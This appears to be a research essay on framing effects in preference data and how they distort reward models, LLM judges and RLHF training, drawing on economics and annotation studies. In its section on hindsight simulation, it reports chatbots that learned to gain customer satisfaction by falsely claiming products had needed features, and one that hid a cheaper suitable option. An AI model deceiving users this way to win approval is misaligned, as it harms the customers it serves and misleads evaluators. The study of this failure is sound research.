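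Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, distinguish two sources of incomplete preferences. One is imprecision, as in the nausea example. They consider framing effects caused by imprecision neither good nor bad in a single choice, as long as the person never picks a definitely worse option. The other is a conflict between values that the person has no settled way to resolve. They borrow Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between supporting his mother and fighting the Nazis.

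When a person's values conflict, different descriptions may draw attention to different values. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a rational person should be able to see such a problem from each side, and Sher and McKenzie suggest that some framing effects may reflect this ability. However, someone who knows that both descriptions refer to the same outcome has less reason to hold a preference under only one. Sher and McKenzie acknowledge that a full account would have to explain how people should reconcile conflicting values, which standard theories of choice don't attempt.

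Lack of knowledge can look much like incomplete preferences. An annotator may not know which of two legal answers is better, even though one would serve the annotator's goals better. Slightly improving either answer wouldn't settle the choice. Showing the annotator the outcomes should settle it, whereas the patient with imprecise values already knows the outcomes and still can't rank them.

Incomplete preferences don't justify every combination of choices. McKenzie and colleagues accept that choices that are harmless on their own can add up to a worse result, as happened in Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles.

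### Whether people stand by their inconsistent answers

Someone shown both versions together can say whether answering them differently was a mistake. In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, people answered framing problems, then compared two versions of a problem and said whether the two should be treated the same. The paper uses the term "true framing effect" only when a person answers the versions differently but agrees that they deserve the same answer.

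Kahneman and Tversky believed that most framing effects would meet this standard. In 1984 they wrote that people who see their conflicting answers are typically puzzled and wish to obey invariance, but still feel drawn to both answers. Kahneman repeated the claim in his Nobel biography, where he wrote that people who show framing effects "wish their minds were able to avoid them". McKenzie and colleagues point out that neither passage includes data on how many people feel this way.

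In a 1993 study by Frisch, some participants gave different answers to the two versions of the epidemic problem. Of these, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said that the versions should be treated the same. Kahneman and Tversky were therefore right about many people, but the others did not consider their inconsistency an error.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested whether arguments would change people's minds. In the experiment on a doctor's choice between "80% cured" and "20% remain sick", they gave participants an argument for invariance, an argument about information leakage, both or neither. The arguments had no significant effect on whether participants thought the doctor's wording should influence the patient.

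In another experiment, participants read that some ground beef was "85% lean" and, separately, that it was "15% fat". After each description, they rated how lean or fatty it was compared with other beef on the market. The two ratings differed for 45% of participants. The researchers then put the descriptions side by side, explained that only the wording differed, and let participants change their ratings. Only 15% of participants did, mostly to make their two ratings match, so at least 30% kept different ratings.

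If people correct answers that they regard as slips, slips explain at most a third of the inconsistent ratings. Inference is a plausible explanation for many of the others. People tend to mention fat when there is more of it than usual, so a rater asked to compare the beef with other beef may infer from a mention of fat that it is fattier than most.

Participants also rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two descriptions, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6. The average was 4.7, slightly on the unreasonable side, but people who had given the two descriptions different ratings averaged 6.4, and the others averaged 3.3. After everyone read arguments for invariance and for leakage, only 2% changed their beef ratings. The average reasonableness rating rose to 5.4, so the arguments slightly weakened support for invariance.

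A third experiment used a modified epidemic problem, in which leakage is a less likely explanation. The same participants chose the sure programme 71% of the time under the gain wording and 55% under the loss wording. About 20% of individuals showed a framing effect. If that figure includes everyone who switched, about 18% switched in the usual direction and 2% in the other. People with no preference would presumably have switched in both directions about equally often.

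These participants then rated how reasonable it was to answer differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who had shown a framing effect averaged 1.3, compared with 0.1 for the others. This time, the argument against invariance was that people can reasonably see a hard problem from several perspectives and adopt different goals. Neither this argument nor the one for invariance had much effect on the ratings.

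These experiments have limitations. People who have just answered inconsistently have a motive to call their inconsistency reasonable. The third experiment's results cover only the 53% of participants who passed a hard comprehension question about the arguments. McKenzie and colleagues also note that the wording of the arguments may matter, and that Nielsen and Rehbeck got rather different results with another method. The experiments still give reason to doubt that an annotator who sees both versions will want to give them the same answer.

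The tester also needs to know how often people revise answers for no good reason. The tester can measure this by offering the same chance to revise when a person's two answers already agree. If people change 10% of consistent answers and 15% of inconsistent ones, most of the revisions probably don't come from noticing an error.

### No preference, or a preference made on the spot

Repeating an item with the same wording should expose evaluators who have no preference, because they should change their answers as often when the wording stays the same as when it changes. In 1964, Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related, as though many of them had no opinion.

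An annotator with an incomplete preference may still give a stable answer when a comparison is repeated in the same session. McKenzie and colleagues describe research on "coherent arbitrariness", in which people make an arbitrary first choice and then stick to it in later, related choices. A longer gap between repeats would help, since annotators would be less likely to remember their first answer.

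Ghafouri and colleagues propose sorting annotators' responses into four categories, each with its own sign and remedy.

| Category | What it is | Typical sign | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer with no real preference behind it | Different answers to the same item | Exclude it or reduce its weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference made on the spot from whatever stands out | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
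| Measurement artifact | The result of confusion, carelessness or a faulty task | Illogical ratings, or answers that depend on order | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | Consistent answers on all these tests | Use it for training |

The cause of the variation matters for training. Suppose an annotator chooses response A over response B in 75% of contexts. The Bradley-Terry model treats this as a score gap of about 1.1 in A's favour. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that interpretation if the annotator has a weak preference that varies with legitimate considerations. But the annotator could also be choosing whichever response comes first, if A came first in 75% of the comparisons. A developer who sees only the totals can't tell these cases apart.

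The proposed signs don't separate the categories well, though. Different answers to equivalent wordings are supposed to indicate a constructed preference, but they could also come from a reasonable inference, a changed forecast, a liking for the wording or inattention.

The researchers' classification also depends on more than the signs. All 44 inconsistent PRISM cases involved identical items, so by that test alone they should all be non-attitudes. But Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. To decide, they considered what the conversation was about, how good the response was, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

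For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Another annotator gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question. The researchers called this a measurement artifact because the annotator probably hadn't read the reply the first time.

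These guesses are sensible, but the ratings provide little support for them. The average gap between an annotator's two ratings was 36.5 points for non-attitudes, 33.1 for constructed preferences and 31.0 for artifacts. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were labelled non-attitudes, and none of the 18 with subjective, value-laden or task-based content were. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as evidence for the categories, but some association was inevitable because they had used the type of content to assign them. They acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may produce identical behaviour.

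Their treatment of PluriHarms has a similar problem. If an annotator's ratings of two equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points, they attributed this to a constructed preference. If an annotator rated the less harmful of two different prompts more than 15 points above the more harmful one, they attributed it to a non-attitude. For instance, one annotator gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

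If an annotator picked every rating at random between 0 and 100, their ratings on equivalent prompts would differ by more than 30 points 49% of the time, which would count as constructed preferences. On different prompts, they would rate the milder one more than 15 points higher 36% of the time, which would count as non-attitudes. The same behaviour would therefore be classified differently depending only on the choice of prompts. The actual rates were 16.7% and 7.9%, so most annotators were not rating at random.

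It would help to repeat some items unchanged, to get a baseline for how inconsistent each annotator is. If rewording adds inconsistency in one direction beyond that baseline, the annotator is reacting to something in the wording, and the tester can try the coin toss and the other changes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

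The suggested 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator are enough to catch only severe problems. If an annotator agrees with themselves on 16 of 20 repeats, the margin of error on that 80% is about 18 percentage points. The tester could estimate the self-agreement rate for a whole group much more precisely.

Inattention is harder to rule out. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. But an annotator can pass an attention check and still skim the next item. Asking annotators to review both of their answers is a more direct test. An annotator who had misread an item should correct that answer and be able to say why, whereas one with no view may make the answers match without caring which one changes. An "unsure" button would also let annotators say they have no view, which a forced choice prevents.

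Annotators can also be consistent while interpreting the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may pass every repeat and rewording test, but combining their choices would mix answers to two different questions.

### A price for the preferred wording

If an evaluator likes one wording better, that preference should persist through the coin toss, the revealed outcome and an exact repeat. It may also persist when the evaluator sees both versions together. To measure how much the wording matters, the tester can make the preferred version worse step by step. Buecheler and colleagues did this by raising the prices of products, but here the tester lowers the number of recoveries. If an evaluator prefers "90 of 100 patients recover" to "10 of 100 do not", the tester replaces the 90 with 89, then 88, and so on. An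 evaluator who switches at 89 was using the wording only to break a tie. One who doesn't switch until 82 still preferred the wording at 83, and so was willing to accept seven fewer recoveries per hundred for it.

An evaluator who takes the favourable wording as a sign of some unstated advantage would also accept fewer recoveries. The tester should therefore combine the measure of how many recoveries the evaluator would give up with the coin toss and a full account of the outcome.

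Accepting fewer recoveries to get a preferred wording is hard to defend, but preferring one wording to another is not always a fault. Someone who has trouble with long sentences has a good reason to want short ones. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, treat preferences about style as ones an evaluator should respect. Their benchmark describes 288 fictional users, each combining one of 18 sets of values from a global survey with one of 16 sets of tastes in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

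An evaluator reads a user's profile and picks the response the user would prefer. In a third of the pairs, both responses take the same position and differ only in style, so the correct choice is the one in the user's preferred style. An evaluator that ignored wording would have to guess on these pairs.

The researchers tested four language-model judges and two reward models. The best was about 75% accurate when it had the user's full profile, compared with over 99% when the profile contained only the relevant facts. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly with such a profile.

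When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's style, and the instructions didn't specify which mattered more, all six evaluators tended to follow style. On average, they chose the style match 33 percentage points more often. The bias remained when the researchers replaced the full profile, which had about 200 statements about values and only four about style, with four statements of each kind. The relevant values may have been harder to find in the full profile, but that doesn't explain the bias with the shorter one.

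Ghate and colleagues also ran the comparisons without any profile. Most evaluators then favoured long, formal and difficult responses, though Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. One could therefore test whether an evaluator is following the user's preferences or its own bias by switching the profile from a user who likes long answers to one who likes short answers. An evaluator that still picks the long answer is following its own bias.

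The benchmark can't show how many real people have such preferences, because the researchers assigned the styles. The versions in each pair also differ in more than wording. The longer versions averaged 218 words and the shorter ones 49, and the longer ones were written under instructions to add extra examples and background. The confident and tentative versions express different degrees of certainty. A user who prefers one version may therefore want its content as well as its style.

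### Which causes apply to a reward model

A standard reward model gives each text a fixed score, so its ranking doesn't change when exactly the same comparison is repeated, and its preferences are complete even if the annotators' were not. It also can't compare two versions and revise its answer.

Annotators' incomplete preferences can still affect the scores. Suppose annotators choose by wording only when they can't rank two treatments. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to add a bonus to every response that uses the wording they favored. The bonus could reverse rankings the annotators were sure of.

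A reward model's rankings can resemble those of an inattentive reader if its score hardly changes when the recovery rate falls from 90 to 50. A small effect of wording could then easily outweigh a large difference in recoveries.

The two most plausible causes would both lower the score of a hedged response. A reward model may have learned that hedged answers are more often wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' test, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. The model may also have learned that annotators dislike hedges even in correct answers.

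The two explanations imply different results when the evaluator has other evidence about the answer. The difference between 53% and 32% is about 0.87 in log-odds. If a hedge is equally informative whatever else the evaluator knows, seeing one should lower the evaluator's confidence in an answer from 50% to about 29%, but from 99% only to about 98%. A simple dislike of hedges would lower the response's score by the same number of points in both cases.

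A tester could therefore put the correct answer in the prompt and measure whether the penalty on hedges shrinks. The tester should also check that adding the answer widens the score gap between right and wrong responses, because if the reward model can't use the answer, the penalty would not change, whatever its cause.

The size of the change in score is better evidence than how often the unhedged version wins, because a hedging penalty that shrank from three points to a tenth of a point would still leave the unhedged version ahead. Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the unhedged version of a correct answer almost as often on questions it got wrong as on those it got right. That could reflect a fixed penalty or one that differs in size between the two groups of questions.

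A changed forecast is harder to trace in a reward model because the model learns from annotators' choices, not from their reasons. If annotators favoured "recover" because they expected more patients to accept the treatment, the model may have learned only to score that word higher. Adding a description of the outcome to the prompt might not undo this. Developers can instead show annotators the outcome before they choose, as hindsight-feedback methods do.

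A tester can run more of these tests on a language-model judge than on a reward model. The tester can tell the judge about the coin toss, show it both versions and invite it to revise its verdict. But the judge may revise its verdict only because the tester asked, so the tester should also invite it to reconsider verdicts that were already consistent.

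## What a failed test says about preferences over world states

Once a tester knows that wording changes an evaluator's choices, a developer still has to decide how much those choices reveal about the outcomes the evaluator wants. It helps to write the score of a response d as a sum of three parts:

u(d) = E[v(o) | d] + w(d) + ε

E[v(o) | d] is the average value of the outcomes the evaluator expects after reading d. w(d) is the value the evaluator places on the wording itself, and ε is noise that varies from one judgment to the next. The outcome-only assumption leaves out w and replaces the evaluator's forecast with the actual outcome.

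Different causes of a failed test affect different parts of this sum. Hints in the wording and expectations about whether patients will accept the treatment change the forecast, while a liking for the word "recover" raises w. Careless readers and people with no view mostly add noise, although a careless reader who always picks the longer text adds to w instead. Incomplete preferences don't fit the formula, because v gives every outcome an exact value.

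A single choice depends only on the totals, so the tester has to repeat items and reveal outcomes to separate the parts. A reward model trained on many comparisons averages out the noise but keeps any effect that pushes in the same direction every time.

Noise also sets the scale of the log-odds. If an evaluator becomes twice as noisy, the bonus of 0.8 for "recover" falls to 0.4, and the advantage of five extra recoveries in a hundred falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The wording is still worth eight extra recoveries in a hundred, because both effects shrink by the same factor. The ratio of the two effects is therefore better for comparing evaluators than the size of either effect alone.

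### Passing every test with a false belief

If an evaluator judges responses only by their actual outcomes, w is zero and the forecast is correct under any wording, so both members of a redescription pair get the same score, apart from noise. An evaluator who fails the test therefore can't be judging by actual outcomes alone. A failure doesn't prove that the evaluator cares about wording for its own sake, since the wording may have changed the forecast.

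Invariance is not sufficient, however, because an evaluator can get perfect results on both tests and still rank the treatments the wrong way round. Suppose the treatment that cures 90 patients in 100 comes as tablets and the one that cures 85 comes as an injection, and both responses mention this. An evaluator wrongly believes that trials of tablets always overstate recoveries by 10 in 100, so it expects 80 recoveries from the tablets and 85 from the injection, however the responses express the rates. At 0.1 in log-odds per recovery, the gap is −0.5, so the evaluator picks the better treatment 38% of the time in each of the four pairings of test B. In test A, it picks each description half the time.

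In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) describe a similar problem in economics. People choose between a small payment now and a larger one later, and the experimenter varies which is the default. Someone who ignores the default but gives too much weight to the present will take the small payment under either default, although by their own long-term standards they should wait.

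A redescription test compares an evaluator's choices with one another, so it can't detect a mistake that affects them all equally. To detect such a mistake, the tester has to include pairs in which one outcome is known to be better and check how often the evaluator picks it.

### How much of a ranking survives

Some comparisons can still be useful after a failed test. Suppose wording can shift an evaluator's choices by at most 0.6 in log-odds. The table shows how often the evaluator would pick the better outcome when the wording is neutral, works against that outcome, or favours it.

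| Neutral wording | Wording against it | Wording in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 73% |
| 65% | 50% | 77% |
| 80% | 69% | 88% |
| 95% | 91% | 97% |

For example, an 80% preference is 1.39 in log-odds, and subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.79, or 69%. The 60% preference is only 0.41, so the same subtraction reverses it. A developer can trust the direction of any preference stronger than σ(0.6), or about 65%. This requires 0.6 to be an upper limit on the effect of wording, because if it were an average, wording would matter more than that on some questions.

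When each person sees only one version, the developer has only group totals. Goldin and Reck show how to infer preferences from these totals, assuming that people who would make the same choice under both versions prefer what they choose. Their method applies to the lung cancer study, in which 82% of respondents chose surgery after reading survival figures and 56% after reading mortality figures. If nobody would choose surgery only after reading mortality figures, then 56% would choose surgery either way, 18% would choose radiation either way, and 26% would change their choice with the wording. About three quarters of the consistent 74% prefer surgery. Between 56% and 82% of the whole group must prefer surgery, so a majority prefers it even if everyone whose choice depends on the wording prefers radiation.

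The epidemic problem gives a much less definite answer. In it, 72% of students chose the sure programme under one wording and 22% chose it under the other, so half of the students would change their choice with the wording. The share who prefer the sure programme could be anywhere from 22% to 72%.

These limits assume that the wording pushes everyone in the same direction. When LeBoeuf and Shafir gave the same students both versions of the epidemic problem, 7% switched in the unexpected direction. If the developer allows for any number of such people, the range for surgery widens to between 38% and 100%, so a majority for surgery is no longer certain.

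People who follow the wording may also have different preferences from those who don't. Goldin and Reck studied pension plans that enrolled employees either by default or only on request. Employees who were more sensitive to the default were more likely to want to enrol, so counting only the consistent employees would underestimate the share who wanted to. As one remedy, Goldin and Reck propose varying something that affects how easily people are swayed but not what they want, such as time pressure. A tester could give some annotators less time and use the resulting change in answers to estimate the preferences of those who follow the wording only when rushed.

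### Keeping only the rankings that hold under every wording

In *(A, f)*, the economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008) give a general way to describe choices that depend on presentation. They write a person's choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. A frame is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and the option a shop selects by default.

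In test B, A contains the two treatments and f is one of the four pairings of descriptions. Without noise, an evaluator with a bonus of 0.8 for "recover" picks the better treatment in three of the pairings and the worse one in the fourth, where only the worse one has the favourable wording. A developer who recorded only which treatment won would see each win sometimes, and might mistake a predictable effect of wording for randomness.

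The definition of a frame excludes anything that bears on the merits of the options. A hedge that expresses real doubt is therefore not a frame, and neither is a description that reveals relevant information.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule for such cases, which ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any frame. They prove that this is the most informative rule that never ranks an option the person chose below another that was available. They also prove that the ranking contains no loops, but this requires knowing what people choose from larger sets as well as from pairs. AI developers often have only choices between pairs. If an annotator chooses response A over B, B over C and C over A, applying the rule to those pairs gives a loop.

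This caution leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose eleven treatments cure 80, 81, and so on up to 90 patients in 100, which gives 55 pairs. The table shows how many of these pairs the rule ranks if a noise-free evaluator likes one wording as much as a given number of extra recoveries.

| Value of the preferred wording | Pairs ranked | Pairs unranked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | 0 |
| 2 recoveries | 36 | 19 |
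| 6 recoveries | 10 | 45 |
| 8 recoveries | 3 | 52 |

The rule can leave two outcomes unranked without treating them as tied. If the wording is worth six recoveries, the rule doesn't rank 90 recoveries against 85 or 85 against 80, but it ranks 90 above 80, which it couldn't do if the first two pairs were ties. Bernheim and Rangel show that the rule approaches the standard theory as the inconsistencies shrink, so little would be lost if an evaluator used wording only to break near-ties.

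Real evaluators are noisy, so "never" is too strict for most preference data. A workable version is to rank one outcome above another if the evaluator picks it more than half the time under every wording. With a maximum shift of 0.6, this keeps the 80% preference and drops the 60% one.

The result also depends on which wordings the tester includes, since adding more can only remove rankings. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person multiplies each option's value by its number of advertisements and picks the option with the highest result. Enough advertising can make any option win, so no option ranks above any other, even though the person values them differently.

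In another example, a person notices options in one order and prefers them in another, and sometimes has time to consider only the first option they notice. One option then ranks above another only if the person both prefers it and notices it sooner. Anyone who reads this ranking as a record of preferences gives attention the same weight as preference. An annotator who skims may mix the two in the same way.

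Bernheim and Rangel allow a researcher to recover some rankings by excluding choices people made after misreading information. In their example, someone chooses differently when part of the description is in writing, and turns out to have been reading in a dark room. Similarly, a tester could exclude verdicts from annotators who can't correctly report the recovery rates afterwards.

They are more sceptical about asking people which of their conflicting choices they endorse. The answer is another choice, made under its own conditions, and there may be no good reason to give it priority. This is a problem for the practice of showing annotators both versions and accepting their revised answer.

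### Selection among equivalent wordings

A small effect of wording can become a large one when developers use scores to select responses or train models. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose it writes 16 responses that all recommend the same treatment and differ only in wording, and that their scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. Selection then raises the score by an average of 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, without changing the patient's prospects. With 64 responses, the average gain would be about 2.34 standard deviations.

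Usually the responses differ in their outcomes too. Let s_v be the standard deviation of the scores due to outcomes and s_w the standard deviation due to wording, and suppose the two vary independently. If m is the average highest value for n draws, the expected gains are:

Gain in outcome value = m × s_v² / √(s_v² + s_w²)

Gain from wording = m × s_w² / √(s_v² + s_w²)

If outcome value and the effect of wording both have a standard deviation of 1, selecting the highest-scoring of 16 responses raises the score by 2.50, with 1.25 from better outcomes and 1.25 from wording. A developer who looked only at the score would overestimate the improvement by a factor of two. If the standard deviation for wording is twice that for outcomes, 80% of the gain in score comes from wording.

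Outcomes still improve in this calculation, but by less than the score does. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) examines the extreme case by adding random noise to an otherwise perfect reward model. It finds that once the noise dominates, best-of-n is no more accurate than the original model, even with unlimited samples.

Selection makes outcomes worse only if the wording that scores well tends to accompany worse outcomes, as unjustified confidence might. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance commonly rises with n and then falls, because very large samples include unusual responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that selection can only find wording the model already produces. If 1% of a model's responses contain a phrase that the reward model greatly overrates, a sample of 16 has a 15% chance of including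 one, and a sample of 64 has a 47% chance.

Reinforcement learning can make even a rare wording common. It typically maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of one wording against another by:

exp((difference in score) / β)

With the smaller bonus in test A, 0.2, the evaluator picked "90 of 100 patients recover" 55% of the time. If the reward model learns that bonus accurately and the original model uses both wordings equally often, then with β at 0.05 the odds of the favoured wording become e⁴, or about 55 to 1, and the trained assistant would use it about 98% of the time. Real training may stop short of this, but it could still turn a preference that annotators barely showed into something the assistant does almost every time.

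That habit might be harmless when the choice is between "recover" and "do not recover". It would matter more for hedges, because if an assistant nearly always dropped them, readers couldn't tell which answers to check. Training a reward model to score paraphrases alike reduces s_w, and removing the uncertainty direction reduces the part of s_w that comes from hedges.

### Judging advice after its outcome

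Training can also exploit the evaluator's forecast. Liang and colleagues compared two ways of valuing a response. Foresight value is the worth of the outcome the evaluator predicts after the conversation, which is the forecast term in the decomposition. Hindsight value is the worth of the outcome once the evaluator has seen it or a simulation of it. An assistant can raise a response's foresight value by making the evaluator too optimistic, even if the outcome gets worse.

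Their main experiment was a shopping task. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. The shop had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the details, some of which were marked as unspecified, but the customer had to ask about the features. The customer then bought one option or none.

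The researchers scored the result by a fixed rule. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, played a customer who compared conversations with two shops' chatbots and picked the shop with the more satisfactory service. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each task, using 10,000 to train smaller Llama models as chatbots and the rest for validation. In ordinary RLHF, the simulated customer chose right after the conversation, whereas in the researchers' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the customer first learned how the purchase had turned out.

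The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with satisfaction converted to a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains the chatbot with a reward model, and DPO trains it directly on the comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

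As training with immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. Nearly all of them were delighted with the service. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight told the customer that none did.

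These conversations are not redescription pairs, because a false claim about a television changes what the customer buys. The study therefore isn't evidence that customers value wording for its own sake. It demonstrates a weakness that a redescription test could miss. An evaluator who cares only about outcomes, and whose preferences stay the same whether an outcome is described in terms of "recover" or "do not recover", may still reward a response that gives them false hope.

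The repair also worked with people. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants. Half used a chatbot trained with immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the service, found out whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used these decisions to calculate a regret rate.

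| | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, so their first ratings did not indicate which one had served them better. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios and used prewritten chatbot replies.

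The training used only simulated customers. To check them, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios from the training set. The simulated customer agreed with the majority's choice of shop in all ten and matched people's purchases 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample. If the true rate of agreement on shops were 90%, there would still be a 35% chance of agreement in all ten.

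The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfect. When the chatbot's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes for PPO training, true utility was still positive, at 0.12. This is because the simulation doesn't take the chatbot's claims as input, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them. Liang and colleagues also prove that an evaluator's choices get closer to the ideal as they see further into the future, but the proof assumes an evaluator who judges only by results, so it doesn't cover one who also prefers certain wording. The simulated customers had also read the conversations, and they could reward a pleasant manner when asked whether the service was satisfactory.

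Hindsight also fails to correct omissions that the customer never discovers. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models, at $950 and $770, had them. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it and then learned that it had adjustable racks. *Contracts with Framing* models a related case where a seller's framing temporarily changes how buyers value products, and buyers can back out once the effect wears off. The right to back out would not help the dishwasher customer, who never learns about the cheaper model and so has no reason to use it.

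### Noisy preferences, preferences over texts, or no preference

Developers might still treat the comparisons as noisy records of what people want to happen. This assumes that annotators' inconsistencies are random and that collecting more data averages them out. Ghafouri and colleagues think this is reasonable when one response is clearly better.

There is a lot of variation to explain. In PRISM, the scores that one person gave to nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, the figure was 36%, but in more than half of those pairs one prompt really was more harmful than the other. Among the pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, it was 29%. Much of this variation could be random.

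Random variation can't explain an effect that consistently goes in one direction, such as the reward models' penalty on hedges or the reversal in the epidemic problem. A defender of the noise explanation could reply that a better statistical model would include such effects. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that answers with no preference behind them need different treatment from answers that depend on the wording. The defender's reply works if the tester has measured the effect, because the developer can then subtract it. But this amounts to adding w to the model, so the defender has to concede that the raw comparisons were not just noisy preferences over outcomes.

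Another possibility is that evaluators have preferences over the responses as texts. Rubinstein and Salant point out that people may perceive the same object differently. For example, one person may think of a red triangle as a triangle and another as a red object. If an annotator regards "90 of 100 patients recover" and "10 of 100 do not" as two different objects, preferring one to the other is not inconsistent. This interpretation is right for a poem, where the text is what the user wanted. It also suits a reward model, which takes a text as input and scores it.

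However, this reading can fit almost any pattern of choices, so it is uninformative about outcomes. Bernheim and Rangel warn that if every feature of a decision counts as part of the object chosen, each object appears in only one decision and choices provide almost no guidance. They suggest asking whether a feature would still matter in the same way if someone else made the choice. A person who wants a red car still wants a red car if a friend picks it up for them. By that standard, clear wording is part of what a user gets, because the user has to read the response whoever selects it. But the wording that led an annotator to prefer one treatment is not part of the patient's recovery. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, by contrast, argues that frames matter for a person's welfare even though the person doesn't control them when choosing.

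In some cases, a person may have no preference. This is plausible for the person who gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello", and for a patient whose values don't settle whether ten extra recoveries are worth 25 more cases of nausea. It is much less plausible when one treatment cures more patients and is otherwise the same. Goldin and Reck note that if inconsistent choosers have no preference that should count, the only preferences to recover are those of the consistent choosers. For the lung cancer study, that would mean reporting that three quarters of the consistent respondents prefer surgery and leaving out the 26% who were inconsistent.

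The three readings can all be true of the same dataset. An annotator may care about recoveries when the rates are 90 and 50, follow the wording when they are 90 and 89, and have no settled view when nausea is also a factor. A developer could use the first kind of comparison to learn which outcomes annotators prefer and the second to learn which style they prefer, and record the third as undecided. Standard training combines all three into one score, so the assistant will learn to favour one of the two treatments for the patient with nausea even if no annotator had a reason to prefer it.
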